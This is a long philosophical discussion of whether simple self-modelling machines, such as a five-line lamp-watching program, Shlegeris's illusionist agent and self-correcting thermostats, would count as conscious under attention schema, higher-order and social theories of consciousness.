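Suppose a computer with two light sensors watches a lamp on the left and a lamp on the right. It runs through these five lines over and over:

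1. Read L and R, the brightness of the left and right lamps.
2. If L + b > R, set m = L. Otherwise, set m = R.
3. If |m − L| < |m − R|, set e = "left". Otherwise, set e = "right".
4. If e differs from the goal g, change b by 1 (up if g is "left", down if g is "right").
5. If someone asks, print "I am aware of the lamp on the" followed by e.

Line 2 is a simple form of attention. It keeps one lamp's reading in the memory m and drops the other, choosing the brighter lamp unless the bias b outweighs the difference in brightness. The register e holds an estimate of which lamp the program is attending to. Line 3 has no access to the comparison in line 2, so it has to infer the answer from the contents of m.

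For example, let L be 3, R be 7, b be 0 and the goal be "left". On the first cycle 3 + 0 is less than 7, so the program attends to the right lamp. The register correctly reads "right", which differs from the goal, and b rises to 1. The same thing happens on the next four cycles, until b is 5. On the sixth cycle 3 + 5 is greater than 7, so the program attends to the left lamp. The register changes to "left" and b stops rising.

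The register can also be wrong. If both lamps have a brightness of 5 and b is 1, the program attends to the left lamp. But m is equally close to both readings, so e becomes "right" and the program prints that it is aware of the right lamp. If its goal is "left", it also raises b on every cycle to correct an error that it isn't making. The register therefore guides behaviour and can misrepresent its target, which is the program's own processing, not the lamps.

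We can compare the program with attention schema theory using Doerig and colleagues' summary and Graziano's apple example, which involves models of the self, the object and attention.

| What the theory describes | What the program has | Match |
|---|---|---|
| Attention selects some of the available information for deeper processing | Line 2 keeps one reading and drops the other | Yes, though little processing follows |
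| Outside stimuli or the system's own aims can direct attention | Brightness and the bias b | Yes |
| A model of attention keeps up with its changes | Line 3 updates e on every cycle | Yes |
| The model describes what attention is, as something ethereal | e records only where attention is pointed | No |
| The system represents itself and the object | m stands for the lamp's brightness, but nothing stands for the program | In part |
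| The system's claim to be aware comes from the model | Line 5 takes the side from e, but the words "I am aware" are fixed text | In part |
| The same mechanism models the attention of others | Nothing | No |

The fixed text is the most obvious cheat. Replacing "I am aware of" with "I am pointed at" would change nothing else in the program. Muehlhauser's *2017 Report on Consciousness and Moral Patienthood* describes a similar test case, a short program that continuously increases a variable called "my_pain". The variable's name may affect how people feel about the program, but not what the program does.

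A few more lines of code would fill some of the gaps. The programmer could store a short description of awareness, stating that it has no weight, has no parts and belongs to this computer. If someone asked what its awareness was made of, the program would look up the entry and print that it had no parts. But a typed denial imitates Graziano's schema poorly, because the schema simply lacks any detail about the brain's workings. The program would come closer if the part that answers questions could read only e. If someone then asked how the program selects a lamp, it would find no entry and print that it does not know, so the mystery would result from what the model omits.

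Whether this is enough depends on how one defines an attention schema. If the schema only has to map where processing is enhanced, the original five-line program has one. If it must also describe attention and its owner, the longer program has a crude version, and someone who still rejects it is asking for a richer model or one that also covers other minds. If the theory is meant to explain only reports of awareness, the program does not threaten it, because Graziano could expect a system with such a schema to claim to be aware whether or not it had any experiences.

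The program is also an example for higher-order theories, for which Herzog and colleagues gave none. The memory m represents a lamp, and e represents which lamp the program is registering, which is a fact about the program's own state. No conscious inference produces e, so the program meets Rosenthal's restriction on how the higher-order thought may arise. On his view, how a mental life appears depends on the higher-order thought, so when the lamps are equally bright, it would appear to the program that it was seeing the right lamp while it was registering the left. Rosenthal can avoid this consequence by denying that m is a perception and that e is a thought.

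### Programs that people have built

*A Software Agent Illustrating Some Features of an Illusionist Account of Consciousness* (Muehlhauser, 2017) describes a real program that makes more interesting claims about itself. Buck Shlegeris wrote it in Python, and the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy (2017) published the results. They wanted to respond to the complaint that functionalists and illusionists never explain in detail why people judge their own experiences as they do.

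A user can ask the program a question or tell it that it has experienced a colour, which is a number from 0 to 255. The program stores the colours in order. To answer a question, it passes a list of axioms to Z3, a theorem prover (software that works out what follows from a set of statements). The axioms include the differences between colours but not the colours themselves.

Suppose the first three colours are 20, 21 and 150. The program can work out that the first is more like the second than the third, because the differences are 1 and 130. But if a user asks whether the first colour was 20, it answers that it doesn't know, although the number is in its memory. It also has no information about why the number is unavailable. Chalmers had suggested that people find their experiences impossible to describe for a similar reason. Information is lost in cognitive processing, and they have no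 direct access to facts about the loss.

The design leads to the idea of an inverted spectrum, in which one person's experience of red is like another's experience of green. If a second copy of the program stored 255 − x wherever the first stored x, the differences between colours would stay the same size, and both copies would give the same answers about which colours were similar. Shlegeris's program is also told that other agents talk about colours, agree about which ones are similar and cannot name their absolute values either. From this it infers that inverted spectra are possible.

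A third judgement is that people can be mistaken about the world but not about their own experiences. The program derives it from the philosopher François Kammerer's proposal that people have an innate theory of illusion. According to this theory, an illusion of a thing affects a person exactly as really perceiving it would, but the thing is absent. The theory makes illusions of experiences contradictory. An illusion of pain, for example, would affect a person exactly as real pain does, and anyone affected that way is in pain, so the pain would be both absent and present. The program can reach this conclusion without examining any of its own states.

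Muehlhauser does not consider the agent close to deserving moral concern, or a compelling answer to the original complaint. Shlegeris found that Z3 often failed to prove the theorems they wanted unless he phrased them in very specific ways. The logic he used also could not express the claim that two agents could never find out whether their colours matched by asking each other questions. Before the project, Muehlhauser had guessed that programming a proposed mechanism would lead to an interesting clarification in perhaps 20% of cases. He lowered that estimate afterwards, and he and Shlegeris decided not to continue.

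A critic can still use the program against anyone who holds that making such judgements about one's own states is enough for consciousness. Muehlhauser hoped that a longer series of programs would support the opposite conclusion. If later versions reproduced more features of human consciousness in finer detail, people might come to doubt that there was anything else to explain. The existing program does not show which conclusion is right, because its programmers supplied the theory of mind from which it derives its most striking judgement, whereas a human brain must have acquired its theory through evolution or learning.

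Engineers have built more modest self-monitors for practical reasons. One is JobTracker, a program that reassigns a machine's work when the machine stops sending regular signals. On the website Reducing Suffering, Tomasik compares JobTracker's label "failed" with the concept "beautiful" that a person applies to a landscape, since each summarises a lot of detail. He admits that he has not read the source code and is guessing that a variable records the failure.

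JobTracker mostly represents other computers, so it models itself only if we count the whole cluster as one system. That isn't unreasonable, because the machines are working on one task, but a critic would do better with an example that doesn't depend on where we draw the boundary. Game server software, for example, can monitor its own machine's processor and memory use, which Tomasik compares to bodily health.

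He also describes a 2012 classification network by Babu and Suresh. A monitoring component predicts which label the network would give a new training example and how confident the network would be. If the label is correct and the confidence is high, the network may skip the example. If the label is wrong and the example seems to contain significant new information, the component adds a neuron. The component represents the network's performance and uses the result to control how the network learns. This is a better example of a useful self-model than Shlegeris's program, which does not use its judgements to control anything. But nothing in Babu and Suresh's network represents its states as experiences. Nothing obvious prevents an engineer from combining the two designs.

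In his 1983 chapter *A Reason for Doubting the Existence of Consciousness*, Georges Rey kept the computational theory of the human mind and gave up consciousness, as Davor Pećnjak explains in a reply, *How to Eliminate Computational Eliminativism* (2005). Rey argued that unconscious machines can meet all the theory's requirements, so if the theory also explains human beings successfully, the simplest view is that humans are not conscious either. Most critics instead argue that a theory must be wrong if an unconscious machine can satisfy it.

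Pećnjak answers that computational explanations cover only part of one aspect of the mind. Rey's argument also assumes that the only reason to believe in consciousness is that it helps explain something else. Most people would say they believe in their own pain because they feel it. An illusionist would regard that belief as one more judgement to explain, and Shlegeris's program was an attempt to show how such an explanation might work.

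### Whether a machine's records are thoughts

Rosenthal denied that the lamp-watching program has perceptions or thoughts. In *Cognitive theories of consciousness and the trivial realization argument*, Shevlin considers the same reply for his camera with its monitoring unit. Rosenthal's theory requires a thought about what he calls a mental quality, such as a sensory representation of a colour or pitch, and a defender can say that the camera system has neither.

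This is a reasonable answer, since higher-order theorists always meant thoughts and not just any records. Shevlin first replied that another simple machine might meet the standard for a thought, and we can test this with some plausible requirements.

One feature of a thought is that it can combine with other thoughts in reasoning. The entries in the camera's monitor don't combine with anything, but the statements in Shlegeris's program combine with general axioms to yield new conclusions. The theorem prover is sophisticated software, but few people would call it conscious, and adding a list of colours does not seem to change that.

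Edmund Rolls, another higher-order theorist, wants to exclude a computer on which one program merely oversees another, as Tomasik explains on Reducing Suffering. Rolls therefore requires the first-order system to act on the world and receive information about the results, and the higher-order system to understand what the first-order system is trying to do. Tomasik replies that a detailed connection with the world helps a system reason correctly but doesn't explain why the reasoning should feel like anything. An engineer could also meet much of the requirement by putting Shevlin's camera on wheels. The understanding requirement is harder to meet, but "understanding" needs explaining as much as "thought" does.

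Peter Carruthers, whom Tomasik also quotes, instead places a condition on the first-order state, which must be perceptual or something like it, with the fine-grained content that a visual experience has and a belief lacks. This condition counts against the lamp-watching program, whose memory holds one number. It counts less against a camera, which can register far more shades of colour than a person has names for.

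These attempts do not show that a simple machine could meet every possible standard, and Shevlin claims only that there is a risk of this. Having the thought "I am seeing a lamp" may require a concept of seeing, which may in turn require many other beliefs, about eyes, darkness and being mistaken. If so, no small machine has the thought. Rosenthal could then keep his theory, but he would have to ask whether a newborn baby has the thought either.

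Shevlin also argued that this reply suits Rosenthal better than Graziano, because "attention schema" is not an everyday notion. If Graziano objects that the register e is not a real attention schema, he cannot appeal to the phrase's ordinary meaning.

This puts some pressure on Graziano, but he has a reply. Scientists often name a thing before they know much about it, and they improve the definition as they learn more. Graziano could study how human brains model attention and find that their schemas have important features that e lacks. But he would then face Doerig and colleagues' question about which of those features matter for consciousness and which are just incidental to how human brains model attention.

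Shevlin himself suggests a way to avoid the problem. He thinks people refuse to call simple robots conscious because the robots lack broad capacities such as general intelligence, which humans and many animals have to some degree. We could make those capacities part of the criterion and apply it to whole systems. None of the small machines would then qualify, even those with self-models.

This would still leave part of the original problem unsolved, as Shevlin acknowledges. A person with blindsight has the same general intelligence whether a light falls in the blind part of the visual field or the normal part, but is conscious of the light only when it falls in the normal part. A criterion for whole systems cannot explain this difference. A self-model might explain it, if theorists used it only to distinguish conscious from unconscious states in creatures that already qualify on other grounds.

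## Requiring a more complex self-model

A theorist can answer the self-correcting thermostat and the five-line program by saying that their self-models are too simple. This reply denies that every self-model is sufficient for consciousness, but it depends on what makes a self-model complex. A self-model may be large, with many components, rich enough to distinguish many states of the system, or well integrated, so that much of the system uses it. Or it may have a specific feature that small self-models lack, such as symbols connected with the outside world.

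### Size

Herzog and colleagues imagine neurons in a line, each connected only to its immediate neighbours. They see no obvious reason why ten billion of these neurons would have experiences when three presumably would not. The same applies to making a self-model larger. If the thermostat stored its drift estimate in ten billion places, it would still represent only how far off its sensor was.

The human brain also suggests that having many parts is not enough for consciousness. The cerebellum contains most of the brain's neurons, but Schwitzgebel notes that disorders of the cortex tend to affect conscious experience much more than disorders of the cerebellum do.

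However, a line of simple units can perform complex computations. In a system called Rule 110, each cell in a row is 0 or 1, and its next value depends only on its own value and those of its two neighbours. Matthew Cook proved that this system can carry out any computation if the row is long enough and starts in a suitable pattern. Ten billion units in a line could therefore run a complicated program, perhaps one with a rich self-model. The same units could also do almost nothing, so we can't tell from their number alone whether the system is conscious.

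Complicated behaviour is no better as a measure, because even a network of three neurons can behave chaotically. Herzog and colleagues accept that complexity matters but ask which kind or degree is enough, by which mathematical measure, and why.

### Richness and integration

We can measure the richness of a self-model by how many states of the system it distinguishes. Suppose a monitoring program in a data centre records the temperature, memory use and workload of each of 10,000 computers, using a 100-level scale for each quantity. Its 30,000 readings have 100³⁰⁰⁰⁰ = 10⁶⁰⁰⁰⁰ possible combinations. This makes the self-model extremely rich, but hardly anyone would conclude that the data centre was conscious.

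People also have rich self-models that seem to involve no experience. Schwitzgebel points out that ordinary conversation requires a speaker to keep track of her own aims, what her listener knows about them and what they both take for granted. Someone reaching for a cup also constantly monitors and corrects the movement. Much of this happens outside awareness. A higher-order theorist can deny that these processes involve the right kind of self-representation, but then he has to explain what the right kind is.

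Perhaps they lack integration. On the website Reducing Suffering, Tomasik imagines a complex self-reflective algorithm running in an otherwise empty brain, with just enough fake input to keep it going. He doubts that this would be nearly as conscious as a normal brain. When a person reflects on something, the result spreads to many other brain systems, so this kind of rich reflection also requires rich systems to receive it.

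This is a plausible reason for considering the rest of the system, but integration is hard to define as a criterion. If it means the proportion of the system that uses the self-model, the five-line program scores very high, because its register e affects both its attention and its answers, and the program does little else. If it means the number of systems that use the self-model, the data centre could pass by sending its readings to thousands of other programs. A theorist therefore has to specify what the receiving systems do.

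### Metzinger's constraints

Metzinger's *Being No One* contains one of the most detailed proposals, a list of eleven constraints on conscious representation. One, global availability, requires that attention, thought and the control of action can all draw on the representation. Another, perspectivalness, requires that the system's model of the world is centred on a self. Three of the constraints form the minimal set, which produces the presence of a world without a self. The system must integrate its representations into a single model of the world, the model must represent that world as present now, and the model must be transparent.

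A representation is transparent when attention can reach its content but not the earlier stages of processing that produced it. Someone looking at an apple is aware of the apple but not of the visual processing behind her experience, so the apple simply seems to be there. A lucid dreamer, who realises that she is dreaming, can recognise her experience as a representation, so the dream is less transparent. When a person's self-model is transparent, she seems to herself to be the self that the model describes, rather than someone who has a model.

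Transparency is therefore important for explaining why people feel that they are someone, but it is much less useful for excluding small machines. A system can fail to recognise a model as a model because it is too simple to recognise anything. The five-line program, for example, cannot detect that e is only an estimate. Metzinger could require a system that can attend to some stages of its processing and not to others. The thermostat and the five-line program would fail this requirement, but Shlegeris's program, which has only partial access to the colours it stores, may meet it.

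The other minimal constraints raise a similar problem. A robot vacuum cleaner can build a single map of a flat, update it as the furniture moves and steer by it without any means of distinguishing the map from the flat. On a loose reading of the constraints, it has one transparent model of a present world. Metzinger would require much more, including the felt "now" in which people hear several notes as a melody. He describes his constraints at several levels, including how they appear in experience, what they do and how a brain realises them. The descriptions of experience would exclude the vacuum cleaner if it has no experience, but we can't use them to find out whether it does. The descriptions of function could help us find out, but they have to be detailed enough to exclude the vacuum cleaner.

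### Thoughts about the real world

Rolls's theory requires higher-order thoughts to be syntactic, meaning that the system combines symbols according to rules and has thoughts of this kind about its own thoughts. The symbols must also be grounded in the world. In a passage that Tomasik quotes, Rolls explains that the reasoning may go wrong unless the symbols carry all the information that could affect it, such as how light or strong a touch was.

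This requirement excludes a program whose "pain" is only a variable with a suggestive name. It also explains how a thought can be about something outside the system. But a dreamer is conscious, although she hardly acts on the world or observes the results. Her symbols might count as grounded because of her waking past, but that would imply that an exact duplicate of her with no past would feel nothing, which is the same problem as with the thermostat that lightning assembled. If her symbols count as grounded because of how they would work when she woke, a robot shut in a box could have grounded symbols too, as long as they would guide its movements when someone opened the lid.

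An engineer could combine grounding with syntax by connecting Shlegeris's program to a camera and wheels. If the program received its colours from the camera and used its conclusions to decide where to go, its symbols about its own states would be connected to the world. Rolls could then exclude the robot only by denying that it understood its task.

### The attention schema as an indicator

*From cacophony to hierarchy* (2026), a framework for assessing consciousness in AI systems, lists two requirements of attention schema theory: a mechanism of attention and a descriptive model of it.

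Patrick Butlin, Robert Long and colleagues use attention schema theory more cautiously. In *Identifying indicators of consciousness in AI systems* (2025), they derive indicators from several scientific theories and use them to judge how likely a particular AI system is to be conscious. Their indicator for attention schema theory is a predictive model that represents the current state of the system's attention and enables the system to control it.

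The five-line program almost has this in its register e. The register does not predict anything, but an added sixth line could work out which lamp the program would attend to if the bias b rose by 1. The indicator does not require the prediction to be difficult or the model to be rich.

Butlin, Long and colleagues recognise that surprisingly simple systems may satisfy a liberal version of a theory. They find moderate versions attractive but doubt that the evidence favours these over stricter or looser ones. Their method does not require choosing between them, because an indicator only makes consciousness more likely. As a rough approximation, they consider how confident we are that computation can be enough for consciousness, how confident we are in a particular theory, and how closely the system matches the theory's description.

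For example, suppose someone is 50% confident that the right computations are enough for consciousness. If they are, she thinks there is a 20% chance that attention schema theory describes the right ones, and if it does, a 5% chance that the six-line program is a close enough match. On these invented figures, the theory gives her a probability of 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.05 = 0.005 that the program is conscious. The program does not refute her view, because she never claimed that the indicator was sufficient. But her 5% is only a guess about how complex a schema has to be, and the method doesn't settle that question.

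There is better evidence that attention schemas are useful. Wilterson and Graziano (2021) built an artificial agent that had to control its visual attention, and compared its performance with and without an explicit attention schema. *Artificial Intelligence as an Opportunity for the Science of Consciousness* (2025) reports that the agent performed clearly better with the schema. This supports Graziano's claim about what the schema is for. It does not show that the agent was conscious, or how much more elaborate its schema would have to be for it to be conscious.

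### Taking a self-model apart

Tomasik offers a test for proposals like these. We start with a human brain and remove the functions that self-reflection does not need, one at a time. Then we simplify the self-reflection itself, replacing several complicated steps with one simpler step, until we reach something like his short Python program about seeing red. At each stage we ask whether the system is still conscious.

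We can apply the test to the parts of a woman's self-model. The table assumes that each proposal gives a necessary and sufficient condition, and that consciousness in Graziano's theory consists only of the attention schema. The removals are cumulative from top to bottom.

| Part removed | Metzinger's minimal constraints | Rolls's grounded thoughts | Attention schema theory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Her memories of her own life | Conscious | Conscious | Conscious |
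| Her ability to think about her own thoughts | Conscious | Not conscious | Conscious |
| Her model of herself as a subject | Conscious, but not of being anyone | Not conscious | Doubtful |
| Her model of her own attention | Conscious, but not of being anyone | Not conscious | Not conscious |
| Her single model of the present world | Not conscious | Not conscious | Not conscious |

The entry is doubtful because Graziano's apple example also involves a model of the self.

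People with severe amnesia are clearly conscious, so the answer the theories share in the first row is correct. The later rows are harder to check because the removals also reduce the available evidence. Once the woman cannot think about her own thoughts, she can't tell us whether she still has experiences. Schwitzgebel describes a general version of this problem, in which introspecting and remembering an experience may require a higher-order representation. All the experiences people know about could then involve one, even if many other experiences do not.

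Some writers would set a stricter requirement for consciousness than any of these theories. Tomasik quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky's suggestion that people may be conscious only while they are wondering whether they are conscious. This would explain why everyone who checks finds that they are conscious, but it also implies that someone absorbed in a film has no experiences until she stops to think about them. Tomasik himself prefers not to set a threshold. He thinks consciousness declines gradually as we simplify the self-reflection and the mind it reflects on, so the Python program would differ from a person in degree.

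### Why the added conditions should matter

Van Gulick's extra-conditions problem applies to any threshold set in such a table. His examples are the requirements that a higher-order thought occur at the same time as its target and not come from inference. If a state is conscious because a thought represents it, it is unclear why either condition should matter.

Suppose the man who learned of his anger from a friend later has the thought "I am angry" again, this time spontaneously. If the content is what makes the anger conscious, the source of the thought should make no difference.

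A defender can reply that scientists often discover that a condition matters before they know why. People used willow bark to relieve pain long before chemists understood how it worked. This reply is good when there is independent evidence for the condition. There is some for the requirement that the thought not come from inference, because people who infer that they are angry often don't feel angry. But Rolls introduced grounding to exclude computers with an overseeing program. Nobody has tested such a computer and found that it feels nothing, so the exclusion is an assumption and cannot be evidence for grounding.

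Another reply is that the added features do something important. Transparency could explain why people take themselves to be in direct contact with the world, and Wilterson and Graziano's agent shows that an attention schema improves control. This kind of explanation may be enough for an illusionist, who wants to explain why people believe they have indescribable inner experiences. On this view, a self-model is complex enough when it produces those beliefs in the way the human brain does. That gives the illusionist a reason for drawing the line there that does not depend on excluding thermostats. Someone who thinks experiences are more than beliefs about experiences will still ask why having these features should feel like anything.

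Tomasik does not believe that consciousness is an objective thing, so he allows theorists to add conditions because they want to. Alternatively, they could drop the conditions and accept the strange results, such as a state becoming conscious because of a thought that occurs long afterwards. The first option avoids Van Gulick's question only by making the boundary of consciousness partly a matter of choice. This is a serious drawback for most self-modelling theorists, who want to discover which systems are conscious.

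### How closely a system must resemble a human being

Even a well-motivated condition can be loose or strict. Most scientific theories of consciousness describe human beings, and other animals and machines are unlikely to have exactly the same architecture, so theorists have to decide how much resemblance is enough. Shevlin calls this the specificity problem in *Non‐human consciousness and the specificity problem* (2021). SelfAwarePatterns' *The specificity problem* (2022), a blog post about Shevlin's paper, gives global workspace theory as an example. A loose version might include any system in which many parts share information, while a strict version might require the workspace to serve humanlike abilities such as planning and remembering past events.

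For self-modelling theories, a coarse criterion might require a system to use a state about its own processing to control that processing. The self-correcting thermostat meets this criterion. A fine criterion might require thoughts containing the concept of experience, which would exclude the thermostat but probably also cats, dogs and newborn babies. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that researchers have disputed whether even chimpanzees can think about experiences as such.

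Gennaro has tried to find an intermediate criterion. He suggests that an animal without the concept of experience could still have thoughts like "this is different from that", where "this" and "that" refer to its experiences of red and green. The encyclopedia points out that it is hard to see what makes such a thought about the experiences rather than the colours. If the thought only has to refer to an inner state and affect what the animal does next, the register in the five-line program may qualify too.

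The philosopher Jonathan Birch doubts that experiments will show where the line falls. Experiments on people may show that some process is enough for consciousness in a human brain, but not how far we can simplify it before it stops being enough. To learn that from animals, we would already have to know which animals are conscious.

Birch therefore recommends a "theory-light" approach, in which researchers look for abilities that conscious perception seems to make easier for people, then test whether animals have a similar group of them. One such ability is learning that a tone predicts a puff of air when a short gap separates the two. Shevlin defends a modified version, which he calls the modest theoretical approach. He wants researchers to use this kind of evidence to correct theories, and vice versa. They could use a theory to help choose which abilities to look for, then use the results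 to help decide how strictly to read the theory.

This could help with animals. If bees had many of the abilities that depend on consciousness in people, a theorist would have reason to loosen a criterion that excluded them. It helps less with the small machines in the rock objection, because a programmer can reproduce one of these abilities, associating a tone with a later puff of air, in a few lines of code. The theorist would then need to know whether the program had the ability for the same reason that people do, which again depends on how similar the underlying processes have to be.

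### Whether consciousness can have a blurred boundary

The stripping-down test suggests another objection. We can simplify a self-model in very small steps, so there will be cases in which it is neither clearly complex enough nor clearly too simple. Many people think that consciousness cannot have such cases. A sleeper's experience may be dim, confused or brief, but either she has an experience or she doesn't. If both claims are true, being conscious cannot be the same as having a sufficiently complex self-model:

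1. Some possible systems are borderline cases of having a sufficiently complex self-model.
2. No possible system is a borderline case of being conscious.
3. If being conscious were the same property as having a sufficiently complex self-model, the two would have the same borderline cases.

Therefore they are not the same property.

The philosopher Michael Antony argued in 2006 that if people's concept of a conscious state is sharp, and correctly so, then common versions of functionalism, the identity theory and dualism are false, because they connect consciousness with complex physical or functional properties that have blurred boundaries. The problem is therefore not unique to self-modelling theories.

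Jonathan Simon argued for the second premise in 2017. He holds that every borderline case has a description that would show a competent speaker why it is borderline. If someone describes exactly how much hair a man has and where it grows, for example, we can see why he is neither clearly bald nor clearly not bald. Simon then appeals to the claim that zombies are conceivable, meaning that we can coherently imagine someone physically identical to a conscious person but without experiences. If so, no description of a brain will show us that it is a borderline case of consciousness, because we can always imagine the same brain with or without experiences.

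A functionalist can resist this argument by denying either that zombies are really conceivable or that every borderline case has a description from which any competent speaker could recognise it. A medieval speaker who used the word "water" competently could not have learned from a list of molecules why some mixture was a borderline case of water. Similarly, if consciousness is a natural phenomenon whose underlying nature people do not yet understand, ignorance may explain why they cannot recognise a borderline case.

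Theorists who want to keep a sharp boundary for consciousness need to base it on a property that has one. Schwitzgebel mentions that there might always be a definite fact about whether a higher-order representation targets a given state. Complexity works less well because any exact threshold, such as 4,000 distinguishable states, would look arbitrary. The only natural sharp boundary seems to be between no self-modelling and a little. If consciousness begins there, the self-correcting thermostat is conscious, and the theorist has given up the complexity requirement.

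Schwitzgebel defines determinacy as the claim that every experience either definitely occurs or definitely does not, and he thinks it is at most possibly essential to consciousness. In a 2023 paper he defended borderline cases by comparing them with three alternatives. The first is that only human beings are conscious, and the second is that everything is. The third is that consciousness appears suddenly somewhere in the range from the simplest animals to human beings, so that one animal has none and another with an almost identical brain definitely has some. If all three are false, there must be borderline cases. He finds the three alternatives less plausible than borderline cases, since brains and behaviour do not appear to contain a jump large enough to explain the sudden appearance of experience.

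He also replies to people who cannot imagine a borderline case of consciousness. When they try, they usually imagine a faint or hazy experience, which is definitely an experience. They want to know what a borderline state is like, but there is no definite fact about whether such a state is like anything. No borderline case could meet their demand, so we should expect them to fail to imagine one even if such cases exist. This reply removes an argument against borderline consciousness, but it does little to explain what such a state would be.

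Birch describes a different source of indeterminacy. For Birch, consciousness is a physical property that we can identify only by investigation, not by analysing the concept. But several physical properties may always occur together in fully conscious humans, while other animals have some of them without the others. The way people use the word "consciousness" may not settle which of these properties they are referring to. If so, there may be no fact about whether some animals are conscious, or about their moral status as far as it depends on consciousness. Having a self-model and having one with a certain degree of richness could be two such properties, since every conscious adult would have both.

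Accepting borderline cases makes the complexity reply easier to defend. A man with a full head of hair is not bald, although nobody can say exactly how many hairs he would have to lose to become bald. Similarly, a theorist could hold that the self-correcting thermostat is definitely not conscious without saying how much more complex it would have to be. But we know that baldness depends on hair, whereas the theorist still has to show that consciousness depends on the kind of complexity he has chosen.

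## Requiring reasoning about other minds

A theorist could also require a conscious system to reason about other minds. Psychologists call this ability theory of mind. It involves representing what others perceive, believe and want, which stones and thermostats do not do. The requirement also looks less arbitrary than a complexity threshold, because people may model themselves partly to deal with others who are modelling them.

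Theorists who connect consciousness with social life disagree about how close the connection is. Some hold that a creature without theory of mind has no experiences. Others hold that social reasoning only explains why self-models evolved, or that it is necessary only for a sophisticated kind of consciousness.

### Theories that involve other minds

In Graziano's theory, the brain uses the same machinery to attribute awareness to other people and to itself. A woman who sees a child staring at a biscuit thinks of him as aware of it. That is enough for her to predict that he will reach for it, without working out what his neurons are doing. When she stares at the biscuit herself, the same kind of simplified model describes her own attention.

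A commenter on Jemist's LessWrong post *I Really Don’t Understand Eliezer Yudkowsky’s Position on Consciousness* quotes Graziano's argument that any creature that can direct its own attention must have some kind of attention schema. Graziano guesses that most mammals and birds have one. An animal that lived alone could therefore have an attention schema and use it only on itself, so having one does not require reasoning about other minds.

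*What do we know about the consciousness anyway*, another LessWrong post, gives other minds a larger role. It suggests that self-consciousness is a model that learns to predict other such models and then generalises to itself, so a creature with no others to predict would presumably never develop it. But self-consciousness in this sense is a kind of self-knowledge, and whether a creature needs it to feel pain is a separate question.

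Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about artificial intelligence, bases his view on reflectivity, a system's ability to represent its own thinking. In passages that Jemist quotes, he says that once a system models itself, even a very simple process added to it will feel like something. The self-model creates what he calls an inner listener, someone for things to happen to. Yudkowsky thinks a pig lacks most of the reflectivity needed for anyone to be there to enjoy its satisfaction, although people imagine a listener when they hear it grunt contentedly.

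Nate Soares, who defends Yudkowsky in the comments on Jemist's post, says that Yudkowsky's confidence comes from having worked out much of an algorithm that would claim to have experiences for the same reasons that people do, and from finding signs of that algorithm in humans but not in chickens. He says it does not come from an argument that only highly social animals would need to reflect on themselves. Yudkowsky has not named the algorithm's many components, so his critics cannot check whether a small program could contain them all.

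Rob Bensinger, in *Quick general thoughts on suffering and consciousness*, guesses with low confidence that consciousness evolved in response to language. A monkey's screams have to reflect its hunger or pain to some extent, or other monkeys will stop responding. Beyond that, its internal states don't have to be coherent. But a person who can speak tells others about her past, plans and motives, and they can notice inconsistencies. Evolution would then favour brains that represent their own overall state and keep their words and actions consistent with it.

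A related argument starts from a planned theft. Mike Dawson, an American who grew up among the Yanomamö people of the Amazon, describes being woken by two friends who wanted to go fishing. On the way to the river he realised that nobody had said whose boat they would use, and the boys were too young to own one. If he had asked, his friends would have had to give up the trip or admit they meant to take a boat without permission. As long as nobody mentioned it, they could all say later they had not planned anything. The argument is that the boys' brains had to keep what they were doing separate from how the rest of the group would describe it, and that a self-model is a natural way to do this. Monkeys are much worse at keeping the two separate, and one that steals food often gives itself away by cringing.

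This is a reasonable explanation of why people have elaborate self-models, but it does not explain how self-models relate to experience. When the argument appeared on LessWrong, one reader objected that he could stare at a white wall without thinking about himself. The defender answered that even then the wall appears to someone, as his own perception and nobody else's. The reader replied that a rock's perception would belong to the rock in the same way, and that rocks have connected inner layers too. If ownership means only that a state occurs in one particular system, the reader is right, and the warm-rock version of the objection applies. If it means that the system represents the state as its own, the defender has to show that someone staring at a wall does this.

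Michael Timothy Bennett, Sean Welsh and Anna Ciaunica make a more limited claim in a 2024 theory. They rely on Block's distinction between phenomenal consciousness and access consciousness, which is the availability of information for reasoning, speech and the control of action. They also distinguish several orders of self. An organism has a first-order self if it can tell the changes it causes from those it doesn't. When a fly turns, for example, the whole scene sweeps across its eyes, and the fly must not react as though the world had moved. A second-order self is an organism's model of itself as others see it. A speaker needs this to predict how a listener will take her words.

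Bennett and his colleagues argue that human-level access consciousness requires a model of oneself as others see one. They also think that phenomenal consciousness without access consciousness is probably very common, so a creature with no idea of how others see it could still have experiences. To explain why a thermostat isn't conscious, they would therefore have to appeal to its lack of a first-order self or of a living body with needs, rather than its lack of social reasoning.

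### The social self-model argument

In *A Social Self-Model Theory of Consciousness*, the blogger ersatz claims that theory of mind is necessary for any consciousness.

1. To be conscious is to be a subject, as distinct from other subjects, real or potential.
2. A creature can think of itself as a subject in this sense only if it distinguishes private mental states from shared ones.
3. Drawing that distinction requires theory of mind.
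4. So a creature without theory of mind cannot have the thought "I'm conscious".
5. There is nothing more to consciousness than people's conception of it.

Therefore a creature without theory of mind is not conscious.

The third premise is plausible if "private" means hidden from other people. But an animal could draw a simpler distinction without thinking about other minds. When it closes its eyes, it stops seeing the tree in front of it, but it may still steer around the trunk. It could learn in this way that how things look depends on its eyes, while the tree does not. An animal that represented this difference would have a rudimentary idea of its own point of view without any idea of someone else's. Whether it could then think "I'm conscious" depends on what we take that thought to require.

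Even if thinking "I'm conscious" requires theory of mind, it doesn't follow that being conscious does. The concept of being left-handed involves a contrast with being right-handed, so a child who doesn't understand the contrast can't think "I'm left-handed", but she may still be left-handed. Similarly, a sealed letter is private because other people can't read it, so something can be private without having theory of mind.

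The fifth premise is supposed to bridge this gap, and ersatz describes it as almost a tautology. It is one if it means that a state has to fit people's concept of consciousness to count as consciousness, just as a trait has to fit people's concept of left-handedness to count as left-handedness. But to reach the conclusion, ersatz needs the much stronger claim that a creature has to possess the concept of consciousness to be conscious. That claim is far from a tautology, and most people who think that dogs feel pain would reject it.

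An illusionist has some reason to accept this requirement. If having an experience consists entirely in representing oneself as having one, a creature that couldn't represent itself this way would have no experiences. Consciousness would then differ from left-handedness, which a creature can have without representing itself as having it. But the illusionist would still need to show that the representation must involve a contrast with other subjects. In Graziano's theory, the brain represents its own attention as an inner grasp of things. That description doesn't refer to other subjects, and Graziano attributes simpler versions of this representation to animals.

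The argument from ersatz also relies on an analogy with embarrassment. Nobody can be embarrassed without theory of mind, and it would be a mistake to complain that a social account of embarrassment leaves out embarrassment itself. Without the social dimension, the feeling would be something else, perhaps discomfort.

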